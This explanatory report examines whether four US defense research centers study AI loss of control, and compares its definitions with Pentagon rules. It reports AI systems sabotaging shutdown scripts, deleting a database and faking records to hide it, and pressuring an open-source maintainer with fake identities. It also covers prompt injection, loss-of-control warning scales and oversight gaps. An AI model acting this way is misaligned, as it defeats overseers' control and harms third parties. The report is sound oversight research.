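# Whether US defense research centers study loss of control and frontier AI risk

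## The four defense research centers and what their public record can show

Federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) are research organizations that work long term for a government sponsor under special rules. Universities and nonprofits run most of them. NCSES, the federal statistics agency for science and engineering, counts 41, which together spent $31.8 billion on research and development (R&D) in fiscal year 2025. The Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which now also uses the name Department of War) gets much of its independent analysis and research from four such organizations: the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), CNA, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI).

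All four centers work on artificial intelligence. Much of what the military wants to know about AI concerns reliability, the probability that a system performs as specified under stated conditions. Civilian researchers worry more about frontier models and AI agents. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, over many steps, to complete a task. For example, an agent asked to repair a faulty program opens the files, edits them, runs the program and tries again if the fault remains, while a chatbot only writes an answer.

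Systems like these raise risks that a reliability test can miss. A model may find exploitable software flaws for anyone who asks. Automated systems on two sides of a crisis may escalate it without any responsible human deciding to do so. People may also lose the ability to constrain, correct or stop an AI system, which researchers call loss of control. It is not obvious how far the four centers' published work covers these risks, and the coverage may well differ between centers.

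### The rules for an FFRDC

*35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* sets the basic rule for these centers, known as FFRDCs. It is a section of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs how federal agencies buy goods and services. An FFRDC meets a long-term research need that neither the agency's own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as effectively. To do that, it gets more access than a normal contractor to government and supplier data, including sensitive and proprietary data, and to government employees and facilities. In exchange, it must operate in the public interest with objectivity and independence, stay free of organizational conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor, the agency that funds it and is responsible for its overall use.

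The centers' business is limited because they can read companies' confidential data, which would make it hard for them to bid against those companies fairly. FAR 35.017 states only that the government does not intend such competition. The Department of War's *Class Deviation*, a memo to the Pentagon's contracting offices, told them to use a revised text, *FAR Overhaul*, starting February 1, 2026. *FAR Overhaul* prohibits the competition outright and keeps the policy on access and independence almost unchanged. A center may still work for an agency other than its sponsor, but only when the private sector cannot supply the work, and its sponsoring agreement must state whether it may accept such work.

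Agreements between a sponsor and a center last at most five years. Before renewing one, the sponsor must review whether it still needs the center, whether someone else could do the work, and whether the center has remained objective and familiar with the sponsor's needs. All work must fit the center's purpose, mission, general scope or special competency. A center therefore cannot open a large program on loss of control just because its researchers think the subject is important. Someone in government must agree that the work belongs there, and normally must also fund it. *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a Congressional Research Service report (Gallo 2026), lists "mission creep" among the issues that interest members of Congress.

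The Department of War memo classifies Lincoln Laboratory, the SEI and one of IDA's centers as research laboratories, and allows them to respond to government solicitations for programs that promote research or technology transfer. The memo does not include CNA or IDA's main center in this group.

### Who runs the centers, and what they do

Strictly speaking, IDA is the operator of three FFRDCs. The spending figures below come from NCSES's *FFRDC Research and Development Expenditures* (2026). They cover R&D spending in fiscal year 2025, which may not be a center's whole budget.

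| FFRDC | Operator | Sponsor | R&D spending | Type of R&D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems and Analyses Center | IDA | Office of the Secretary of Defense | $248.1 million | All applied research |
| Center for Communications and Computing | IDA | National Security Agency | $89.0 million | Half applied research |
| Science and Technology Policy Institute | IDA | National Science Foundation | $8.4 million | All applied research |
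| Center for Naval Analyses | CNA | Navy | $109.6 million | All applied research |
| Lincoln Laboratory | MIT | Office of the Secretary of Defense | $1,504.1 million | 59% experimental development |
| Software Engineering Institute | Carnegie Mellon University | Office of the Secretary of Defense | $157.0 million | 94% experimental development |

As the last column shows, CNA and IDA's main center mostly produce studies, while Lincoln Laboratory and the SEI mostly build things. Lincoln is about six times the size of the next largest center in the table, so a marginal topic there can receive more money than a major program at CNA.

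IDA's Systems and Analyses Center, in Alexandria, Virginia, dates from 1956 and first studied weapon systems, tactics and force structure. Its work now includes costs, intelligence, AI and cyber capabilities, and support for test and evaluation, according to Institute for Defense Analyses' *Systems and Analyses Center*, a 2025 overview. The center does no work for commercial firms. One of its seven divisions handles operational evaluation, and IDA supplies technical expertise to the Pentagon's weapons testing office, which must approve any weapon system before it goes into full production. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that office's civilian staff cut from 118 to 30, and CBS News reported that this also affected IDA. IDA's two smaller centers are the Science and Technology Policy Institute, which mainly supports the White House science office, and the Center for Communications and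 Computing, which works on the mathematics of cryptology for the National Security Agency, according to Institute for Defense Analyses' *About IDA*.

CNA is a nonprofit in Arlington, Virginia. Its Center for Naval Analyses does what it calls directed research for the Navy, the Marine Corps and other Pentagon organizations. The center began in 1942 as a group of civilian scientists who helped the Navy fight German submarines, and it is the Navy Department's only FFRDC. CNA still places analysts inside military commands around the world and evaluates every major exercise. Its subjects include strategic competition, recruiting and fighter tactics. A search found no current headcounts for IDA or CNA.

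MIT runs Lincoln Laboratory, in Lexington, Massachusetts, on a no-loss, no-gain basis under a prime contract with the Air Force. About 4,500 MIT employees and 475 subcontracted staff worked there in fiscal year 2025, according to MIT's institutional facts page, *Lincoln Laboratory*. The laboratory develops technology, builds prototypes and hands them to the military or to industry. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *2025 Impact Report* (2026) describes a drone interceptor that costs a tenth as much as current alternatives, and a flight test in which an IBM AI processor identified vehicles on the ground. Air, missile and maritime defense took 20 percent of the laboratory's funding that year, and cybersecurity and information sciences took 6 percent. No mission area is named for AI, and the IBM test suggests that AI work there tends to be part of programs focused on other subjects.

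Carnegie Mellon has run the SEI since it began operating in early 1985. Carnegie Mellon University's *Government, CMU and SEI Leaders Celebrate 40 Years of Advancing Software* records that its staff has grown from 15 to more than 600. The Pentagon renewed the contract for five years in June 2025. PR Newswire's *U.S. Government Renews Mission for CMU's Software Engineering Institute* (2025) names the sponsor as the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering (OUSD(R&E)). The institute became a leader in responding to computer security incidents after the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, struck the early internet in 1988. It has since launched an incident response team for AI, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Renewed Mission*. It also helps the weapons testing office look for vulnerabilities in military software, which OUSD(R&E) cites as an example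 of the institute's work.

RAND, the policy research organization that makes the most natural comparison, operates four FFRDCs of its own, which RAND's *About NSRD* lists.

### From a sponsor's question to a public report

A Pentagon office might ask IDA's Systems and Analyses Center how to test a drone that chooses its own route. If the office belongs to the Secretary's staff, the Joint Staff, a combatant command or a defense agency, it is one of the center's regular customers. A civilian department could also ask, but the Institute for Defense Analyses' *About SAC* says such work is done with the approval of the Office of the Secretary. Either way, the question has to fit the center's mission.

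IDA then puts together a team, often from several divisions. Because the center has special access, the team may be able to read the manufacturer's proprietary data and the military's own test results, which an outside academic could not. The team writes a report, and IDA reviews the draft for quality, independence and objectivity before the sponsor gets it.

Where a finished report goes depends on the contract and the report's contents. The standard clause in the Department of War memo requires a contractor to send the approved final report, not just a summary, to the Defense Technical Information Center (DTIC), the Pentagon's central collection of research reports. Reports classified up to Secret go through a separate, classified channel. A report in DTIC is not necessarily public, because users must be eligible and register. The Pentagon office that controls a technical document also assigns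 it a distribution statement, lettered A to F, and only statement A allows public release. An unclassified report can therefore remain restricted to the government, or to the government and its contractors, indefinitely.

If the drone study is published, it will include an acknowledgment of the government's support and a disclaimer that its opinions are the authors' and not necessarily the agency's. A published report is therefore good evidence that people at a center worked on a subject, but much weaker evidence of what the Pentagon thinks about it.

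Lincoln Laboratory, by contrast, proposes its own programs. Each year a Pentagon committee reviews the proposal and a five-year plan. The committee's 2025 members included the director of the Missile Defense Agency and the acting director of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. The laboratory can propose a new subject, but it has to persuade officials who run weapons and technology programs.

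The independence that the acquisition rules require applies mostly to findings. CNA argues that FFRDC analysts can challenge conventional wisdom and current practice in ways that may be difficult for civil servants and military subordinates. That freedom is probably valuable, but the analysts can't decide alone which research gets funded or released to the public.

### Reading the record

A useful way to judge how seriously a center takes a risk is to check whether each document names the risk, analyzes how the harm would come about, measures anything, and proposes a response. A keyword search is a poor substitute because "trustworthy AI" can refer to almost anything, and a careful analysis of how operators lose control of a system might never use the phrase "loss of control".

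Suppose the risk is that an AI agent keeps working on a task after its operator orders it to stop. A report that includes "agent may not comply with shutdown" in a table of concerns has named the risk. An analysis would explain why this might happen, for instance because training rewarded the agent for finishing tasks and never for stopping. To measure the risk, researchers would give an agent the stop order a few hundred times, under varied conditions, and count how often it failed to stop. A response could be a cutoff switch that the agent cannot reach, or a rule that every agent must pass such a test before it enters service. Work on a risk doesn't have to follow this order, and many policy documents propose responses to risks that nobody has measured.

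What an experiment measures matters as much as whether it measures anything. An experiment on how often an image classifier mistakes a truck for a tank is a serious test of reliability, but it provides almost no information about whether an agent would obey a stop order.

The Institute for Defense Analyses' *Enhancing the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* describes AI services that agencies can commission from IDA, so it is weak evidence of whether IDA studies loss of control. The services include red teaming (deliberate attacks on a system to find its weaknesses), interpretability analysis (study of a model's inner workings) and statistical analysis of how models fail. Any of these methods could serve research on loss of control, but the page mentions neither loss of control nor unintended escalation. Even a mention there would count only as naming the risk.

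The public record also systematically leaves out a good deal of work. Classification falls most heavily on current weapons, intelligence and cyber operations, where an AI failure could do the most damage and a study of one would be hardest to release. Proprietary data creates a similar problem, since a center that tested a company's model under a confidentiality agreement might not be free to publish the results. Some advice may never become a report, especially at CNA, whose analysts work alongside commanders. The spending figures are also incomplete, because NCSES assigns $503 million of federal funding across all FFRDCs in 2025 to agencies it does not list, partly for security reasons. The Pentagon has announced that DTIC, the main archive, will keep 40 of its nearly 200 full-time employees, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Makes Cuts, Plans ‘AI-First’ Transformation For R&D Resource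 Center*. It is unclear whether that will slow the release of reports.

The more likely a study of loss of control was to leave a public trace, the more an empty search counts as evidence that a center never did one. Suppose a reader starts with a 50 percent estimate that a center has studied the subject. If such a study had a 90 percent chance of producing a public document, finding none should lower the estimate to about 9 percent. If the chance were only 30 percent, the estimate should fall to about 41 percent. These inputs are invented, and the real ones surely vary by center. Part of the SEI's job is to move its methods into use across the Pentagon's software programs, which is difficult to do in secret, so a gap in its publications is some evidence that it hasn't studied loss of control. A gap in the publications of IDA's cryptology center is almost no evidence.

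## What loss of control means, and how it differs from malfunction, misuse and enemy takeover

Whether a center has studied loss of control depends partly on the definition, and published definitions conflict. Under some, an AI coding tool that deletes a database has already caused a loss of control, while others apply only when people have no clear way to get control back. In the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons, the phrase for years meant an enemy taking over a weapon.

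### How researchers and lawmakers define it

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, RAND, 2025) defines loss of control as situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. This excludes the software in a missile battery, however badly it fails, because it isn't general-purpose AI. The AI doesn't have to resist oversight, which can also fail when nobody is paying attention. The word "potentially" leaves open whether an incident that did no harm would qualify. Somani and colleagues consider the definition unsettled and recommend that governments work out a shared one with AI developers.

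The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank that works on technology and national security, defines loss of control by what the operator can still do. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) describes a hypothetical state in which an AI system has diverged so far from its authorized constraints that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes. The paper adapts a Cold War intelligence method for anticipating missile launches and troop movements to track how close the world is to that state. An indicator is a behavior to watch for, and an indication is evidence that the behavior has occurred. The seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorized acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralization (competent pursuit of the wrong goal in situations that training didn't cover) and gradual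 drift away from safe behavior. The paper uses them to build a six-level warning scale.

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or production |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2, medium | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings that converge on one indicator |
| 3, high | Several production incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in the same system or context; or indicators growing more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
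| 4, severe | Widespread production incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment, measurable harm; or systems that can operate outside their intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrective measures ineffective and harm at scale; or a system that has successfully pursued misaligned goals on its own, with cascading effects |

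Most of this scale covers events that fall short of loss of control as IST defines it. At Level 1, researchers have seen worrying behavior only in the laboratory, and operators have lost no control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues wrote that all seven indicators had already appeared somewhere but declined to say which level applied in February 2026.

At the AI safety organization Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) sort events by severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They distinguish three degrees:

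- Deviation: some harm or inconvenience that is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control: great damage or suffering that is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control: a maximally severe and permanent outcome, such as human extinction.

To see where real discussions of the subject fall, they reviewed 130 works, identified 40 loss-of-control scenarios and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to estimate an economic cost. They converted each cost into a score with the formula 100 × log(cost) / log($550 trillion), so every tenfold rise in cost adds about seven points. A Deviation scores below 62, which corresponds to $1.4 billion. That is the inflation-adjusted cost at which a 2011 US government risk assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event.

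The dollar figures are the weakest part of the scheme. Stix and colleagues use the same cost estimate for severity and for persistence, so their graph can't distinguish a brief disaster from a milder one that nobody can stop. They acknowledge that cost may not be a perfect proxy. The least costly of the 12 scenarios comes to $30 billion, too much to count as a Deviation, so the category that best fits the incidents seen so far has no worked example.

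Official definitions disagree on whether a loss of control has to last. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Stix and colleagues quote, refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing, and then, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recount, created more than 4,000 fake user records that masked the deletion. The case arguably meets the EU definition, because users couldn't reliably direct the assistant, but it doesn't meet the report's, because they regained control easily.

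A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 defines a "loss-of-control scenario" even more broadly. Any one of several behaviors qualifies, including acting contrary to instructions, exceeding the intended scope and subverting shutdown. Read literally, this definition covers a chatbot that writes two paragraphs when its operator asked for one. Stix and colleagues worry that without a clear definition, people will raise alarms over minor events and others will then dismiss the whole risk as speculation.

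The International AI Safety Report also separates active loss of control, in which the AI system undermines human control, from passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. For example, a military headquarters staff that approved all of a targeting tool's recommendations without reading them would have passively lost control, even if the tool worked perfectly and would stop if asked.

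### What the Pentagon's rules say

Directive 3000.09 has been the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is meant to reduce failures that could lead to unintended engagements. An unintended engagement is a use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. A failure is a loss of intended functionality or an inability to perform as intended or designed, and the listed causes include human error, coding errors, jamming, spoofing (feeding a system false signals) and enemy cyberattacks.

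An engagement is unintended if the commander did not want it, whatever caused the error. If a weapon wrongly destroys a bus, the engagement is unintended whether the cause was a faulty sensor or a wrong goal learned in training. The directive calls for reducing the risk of such engagements to acceptable levels while the weapon still meets its mission. It doesn't require zero risk, because a weapon that never fired would meet that standard but be useless.

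The original edition of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) called for weapons robust enough that failures would rarely cause an unintended engagement or a "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". Some passages shorten this to "loss of control of the system", but the section on testing refers back to the full wording, so the drafters probably had an intruder in mind throughout. The 2023 edition replaced "loss of control" with "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system".

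This history is another reason to distrust keyword searches, since an older Pentagon study that mentions loss of control may be about hacking. Stix and colleagues found other meanings of the term in defense documents, including stolen information, mishaps in air combat and interference with command and control.

The Pentagon's "governable" principle is its closest equivalent to a rule against loss of control in the researchers' sense. It is one of five ethical principles for AI that the secretary of defense adopted in February 2020, and the 2023 directive repeats all five. It commits the Pentagon to designing AI that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to keeping "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". For weapons, the directive also requires that testers analyze unanticipated emergent behavior, that operators have clear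 procedures for switching functions on and off, and that officials verify before fielding a weapon that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. The 2023 edition added a requirement that relevant personnel be able to audit and explain the technology. Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, connects this addition to the rise of deep learning, whose systems are often opaque.

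All of this assumes that an off switch works. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behavior, tested whether AI models would let a script shut them down in the middle of a task. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 initial trials. Telling the models more clearly that shutdown took priority reduced the sabotage but did not eliminate it for every model. The "governable" principle doesn't address a system that interferes with its own deactivation, although a designer who took the principle seriously would presumably have to prevent such interference.

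*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline fell on September 3, and a search found no edition later than January 2023. The memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor their outcomes and take corrective action. According to a summary by the government technology vendor Carahsoft, it also requires that vendors and adversaries must not be able to disable or modify a fielded system without federal approval.

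The future of the ethical principles is less certain. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* takes the order to imply that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. A search found no public withdrawal of the "governable" principle. A Senate defense bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

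### Malfunction, misuse, capture and misalignment

Suppose an Army depot uses an AI agent to order spare parts, and the wrong parts keep arriving. There are at least four possible explanations:

- Malfunction: a software error adds a zero to every order. The agent is trying to do the right thing and failing.
- Misuse: a clerk with legitimate access tells the agent to buy everything from his cousin's firm. The agent does what its user wants, but the user shouldn't want it.
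- Capture: an enemy hides instructions in a supplier's invoice, and the agent reads them and obeys. The agent now works for someone who has no right to command it.
- Misalignment: training rewarded the agent for closing orders quickly, so it substitutes parts that are in stock for the ones that mechanics requested. Nobody told it to do this, and every component works.

Each of these explanations calls for a different fix. A programmer can correct the software error, an audit may catch the clerk, and better security may keep the enemy out. None of these would help with the misaligned agent, because its behavior doesn't come from a bug, a criminal or an intruder. Someone has to notice that it learned the wrong goal and then train it differently.

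Misalignment can be hard to notice because the wrong goal and the intended one may produce the same behavior for a long time. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI player on a video game where a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The player learned to reach the coin every time. When the researchers moved the coin to the middle, the player ran past it to the right-hand end. It had learned to go right instead of to reach the coin, and no test with the coin in its usual place could have revealed this.

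The four explanations are causes, and loss of control is a condition that any of them might lead to. If the depot notices the extra zero and switches the agent off, it has had a malfunction but kept control. Stix and colleagues argue that both misalignment and "pure malfunctions" could set off a loss of control, and that malfunctions would still occasionally happen even if researchers solved alignment completely. A person could also cause a loss of control on purpose by releasing a powerful system that nobody can stop. The same event can therefore be both a malfunction and a loss of control, so an investigator has to establish what caused the behavior and then whether anyone could still have stopped it.

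### Four cases

On February 25, 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot missile battery protecting the area never fired. Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office, traced the failure to the battery's clock. The computer counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count with a 24-bit approximation of one tenth, which was too small by about 0.000000095. After 100 hours of continuous operation, or 3.6 million tenths of a second, the error had grown to about 0.34 seconds, in which time a Scud travels more than half a kilometer. The radar therefore searched the wrong part of the sky and lost track of the missile. Corrected software reached Dhahran the next day.

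This was only a malfunction. The crew could have reset the clock at any time by restarting the computer, but they didn't know they needed to. Under Directive 3000.09, it would count as a failure caused by a coding error, but not as an unintended engagement, because the battery engaged nothing. It also falls outside RAND's definition, which covers only general-purpose AI. A failure can be this severe without anyone losing control in the sense AI researchers mean.

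A drone whose data link is jammed is harder to classify. Its operator can no longer direct it, so in an everyday sense control is lost, but the enemy hasn't captured it, because jamming only cuts the link. The classification depends on what the drone does next. According to CSIS, most of today's unmanned systems need a continuous link and either crash or drift off course without it. In those cases the operator loses the drone, and the danger is usually limited to whatever is where it comes down.

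A drone that can choose its own targets might keep operating after jamming cuts its communications link. Under the 2012 directive, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform that lost communications could not select and engage targets that an authorized operator hadn't already selected. The 2023 edition no longer contains that rule, but it requires any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon that can't complete an engagement within its commander's intended limits to break off or ask the operator for input. With the link jammed, the weapon couldn't ask, so it would have to break off. If it kept attacking anyway, the operator would have no way to stop it, and the drone's software would have caused the continued attack, even though jamming had cut the link.

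The depot's agent is hijacked when it reads the enemy's invoice. Security researchers call this technique prompt injection, and it works because an AI model processes its instructions and its data as the same kind of text. The hijacking matches the 2012 phrase about losing control of a system to unauthorized parties almost word for word, but the directive doesn't apply because the agent isn't a weapon. Protection has to come from the Pentagon's general cybersecurity rules instead. The depot could probably recover by revoking the agent's passwords. Under the International AI Safety Report's definition, the agent would be outside anyone's control only if the enemy lost control of it too.

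The last case comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. In July 2026 it ran cybersecurity tests in which it let agents use the internet and deliberately turned off the AI companies' filters against malicious cyber use. In the most serious incident, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source software project unrelated to the test. When the code needed approval, the agent created fake online identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who recognized the attempt and refused. The institute recorded 17 unsanctioned actions, 15 by the Claude agent and two by an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and found no evidence of harm.

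Misalignment explains this case better than the alternatives. No tester asked for an attack on the project, and no enemy had hijacked the agent. A crash or garbled output would be a malfunction, but this agent carried out a competent plan over many steps. It might still have believed that the maintainer was part of the exercise. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes a mistake of that kind in one of Anthropic's evaluations. Claude reasoned that its action would be an attack on the real internet, then concluded that the environment was staged and went ahead. The prompt in that evaluation had said there was no internet access, whereas the UK agents had permission to use the internet, so the same mistake seems less likely in the UK test. IST's account doesn't rule it out, however.

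Whether the incident was also a loss of control depends on the definition. The agent exceeded its intended scope, which is enough under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. The testers had also failed to direct it reliably, which is arguably enough under the EU code. Nothing suggests they couldn't shut it down, so the incident doesn't meet the International AI Safety Report's definition. On Apollo's scale, the incident is a Deviation at most.

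The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) rates the UK incident Level 2. It gives the same rating to two other cases disclosed that summer, in which OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems and Claude models entered the systems of three organizations during tests. IST chose this rating because the behavior had spread from testing into real systems and the incidents shared one indicator, unauthorized acquisition of resources. It adds that all of them happened with some safety filters off, no real-time monitoring and some route to the internet.

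IST's Level 2 rating for the UK incident looks low by its own criteria. IST finds three indicators in the incident: unauthorized acquisition of resources, deception and manipulation. Two in the same system or context is a criterion for Level 3, and three in a single case is among the criteria for Level 4. IST doesn't explain why neither level applies. Level 4 may require all the listed conditions together, including measurable harm, and the incident caused none. Level 3 is harder to rule out, because its criteria are plainly alternatives. IST may have chosen a lower level because the agent was being tested and not in ordinary use, but the published scale has no such exception for Level 3.

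### What existing defense rules cover

The existing rules for weapons match the EU definition well. The EU code refers to people's ability to direct, modify and shut down a model. The directive requires that engagements follow the commander's intentions, that engineers can quickly reprogram the software, and that there are clear procedures for deactivation. It also covers malfunction and capture in detail. Its requirement that commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" at least addresses passive loss of control.

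The rules cover the behaviors that IST tracks much less thoroughly. The directive has no provision specifically for a system that schemes, conceals its abilities or resists correction. Tests for emergent behavior may miss a system that acts differently when it detects a test, a possibility that Somani and colleagues raise for AI models in general. The directive also has no counterpart to Bounded or Strict loss of control. It is designed to prevent failures and to let operators break off an attack, and it has no plan for a system that spreads beyond the operator's reach.

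The largest gap is in scope. The 2020 wording of "governable" applies to all of the Pentagon's AI, but the reviews and tests in Directive 3000.09 apply only to weapons. CSIS wants the update to extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to the software that selects targets and directs the force. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for a more modest revision. Even the CSIS proposal would cover only software whose actions can lead to killing or destruction. The directive's 2023 text expressly excludes autonomous cyberspace capabilities and any system that isn't a weapon, so it would not apply to an agent on a Pentagon network that did what the agent in the UK test did.

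## Reliability and testing in the work of IDA and Lincoln Laboratory

The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons leave it to testers to find unanticipated behavior before a weapon enters service. IDA has published work on how to do that since at least 2018, when Haugh's *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* surveyed the field for a US–UK meeting on AI. It covered the testing problems that researchers in industry, universities and government had identified, and the gaps that remained in their research.

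### Whose trust, and in what

Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, set out the reasoning behind much of IDA's later work. The Pentagon's research and engineering office sponsored the paper. Tate was writing against a habit of treating trust in AI as a single quality that designers can put into a machine. He replaced it with a definition in three parts. A system is trustworthy to the extent that:

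- it dependably does its intended job well when people use it correctly;
- it dependably avoids doing undesirable things when people use it correctly;
- the people it is meant to work with will dependably use it correctly.

The third condition rules out some machines that work perfectly. A self-driving car that requires its driver to take over suddenly after hours of boredom can't be trustworthy, because people are very bad at monitoring a task they have no part in. Tate also cites AI systems for reading medical images, which helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments. In clinics, the systems raised costs without improving detection, and some patients did worse. Researchers have blamed the "laboratory effect", in which people behave differently when they know someone is studying them.

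Tate then distinguishes an operator's trust in a system from the trust needed to authorize it. An operator's trust is a subjective willingness to rely on the machine, and it changes with experience. A commander or regulator who authorizes the system needs more objective confidence, justified by evidence. Tate calls a system "assured" when the relevant authorities have enough of that confidence to permit its use in specified contexts. The same evidence won't persuade everyone. When American Airlines brought back the Boeing 737 Max, it publicized that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother, which may have reassured passengers but was useless to a regulator.

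This is why Tate thinks design and testing alone cannot build trust into a system. A watchmaker can make a watch accurate without leaving the workshop, but a designer has no comparable way to produce the right level of trust among operators, regulators and the public, who have different information and different worries. Finding out what each group needs often takes trial and error with the people concerned. Testing is still central to his scheme as a source of evidence for an assurance case, which is a set of explicit arguments that a system is trustworthy enough for its intended use. The safety and cybersecurity professions already used such cases routinely.

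Someone could write an assurance case for the claim that the Army depot's purchasing agent stops when a supply officer tells it to. The officer's commander would decide how much confidence the claim needs, and the testers would work out which trials, logs or design features could provide it. An agent that kept buying parts after being told to stop would be doing something undesirable, so it would fail Tate's second condition. His framework can therefore cover loss of control, although he doesn't discuss AI systems that resist their operators.

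One of his conclusions fits frontier models less well. Tate wrote that developers would soon have systems whose use was limited "not by their trustworthiness" but by people's ability to understand and characterize that trustworthiness. He compared this to early civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it could bear. Unlike a bridge, however, an AI model might behave differently while it is being inspected.

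### IDA's research on testing autonomy

IDA's ideas about assurance reached the people who buy and test weapons. IDA's *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?* (2019) describes a framework that works backward from the properties a system should have to the arguments that would establish them, the evidence those arguments need, the measurements that would produce that evidence, and the instruments that could take those measurements. The framework became the basis of a Defense Acquisition University course on testing autonomous systems, which opened to the Pentagon's acquisition workforce in September 2019. The Naval Postgraduate School later recommended the paper and noted that IDA was presenting a second version of the framework to a Navy working group on unmanned vehicles.

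IDA's public *Test Science Research Document Library* collects papers and training materials on test methods. Many entries concern subjects unrelated to AI, such as torpedo simulations, body armor and survey design. Among the AI entries, Wojton, Porter and Dennis (2020) reviewed the literature on testing autonomous military systems and sorted the difficulties into categories, including the complexity of the systems and the structure of the Pentagon's acquisition process. The review makes no recommendations of its own. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020) is the first part of a roadmap for the test community and covers how to assess whether such systems are effective.

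The IDA document closest to researchers' concerns about misalignment is Wojton and Porter's *Briefing to the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board* (2020), on how testing can help avoid unintended behaviors. Testers can't try an autonomous system in every situation it might meet, so to draw conclusions about the untested ones, they have to infer how the system makes decisions. That inference is valid only if they understand what causes the decisions, which they can't do if the system is a black box. The briefing therefore covers techniques for obtaining a model of the system's decision-making and checking that the model is right.

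The AI player that ran past the coin posed the same problem. Wojton and Porter's briefing was about black boxes in general and came before today's AI agents, but a researcher worried about misalignment could accept its argument almost unchanged.

IDA has also run experiments, mostly on people. Wojton, Porter and colleagues (2019) developed a questionnaire that measures how far a person trusts an automated system, and checked it on military-affiliated and civilian samples. Fealing (2022) then tried it outside a military context. The questionnaire predicted about how much people would trust a good system case by case, but overestimated their trust in a poorly performing one. Experiments like these are relevant to passive loss of control, because staff who trust a tool too much may stop checking it, but they don't test whether the tool itself would accept correction.

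Later entries focus more on whole AI systems in realistic use. Vickers, Avery and colleagues (2023) warned that testers often concentrate on an algorithm's accuracy and neglect how the whole system performs, and that traditional operational tests can miss new sources of risk. Miller, Ausman and colleagues (2024) described a hypothetical test of an AI system that combines data from several sources, starting with the accuracy of its output.

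### What IDA publishes on language models

The library's newest entries date from 2024, and none of its abstracts from 2019 onward mentions language models. Three web searches and one search of the preprint archive arXiv found no IDA paper from 2025 or 2026 on language models or agents. However, IDA does work with language models. In its current list of AI services, it promises to keep its testing up to date with research on large language models and other frontier AI. Besides the red teaming and interpretability work mentioned earlier, it offers generative AI benchmarks tailored to each customer's use. IDA also adapts language models to analyze specialized collections of text and uses frontier AI in wargames.

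A tailored benchmark suits an agency that wants to know whether a chatbot can summarize its maintenance reports. It is narrower than a test for dangerous capabilities, which measures what the model could do for someone with bad intentions or on its own initiative. IDA's list doesn't make clear whether its red teams test for dangerous capabilities. They might, and the results might be too sensitive to publish.

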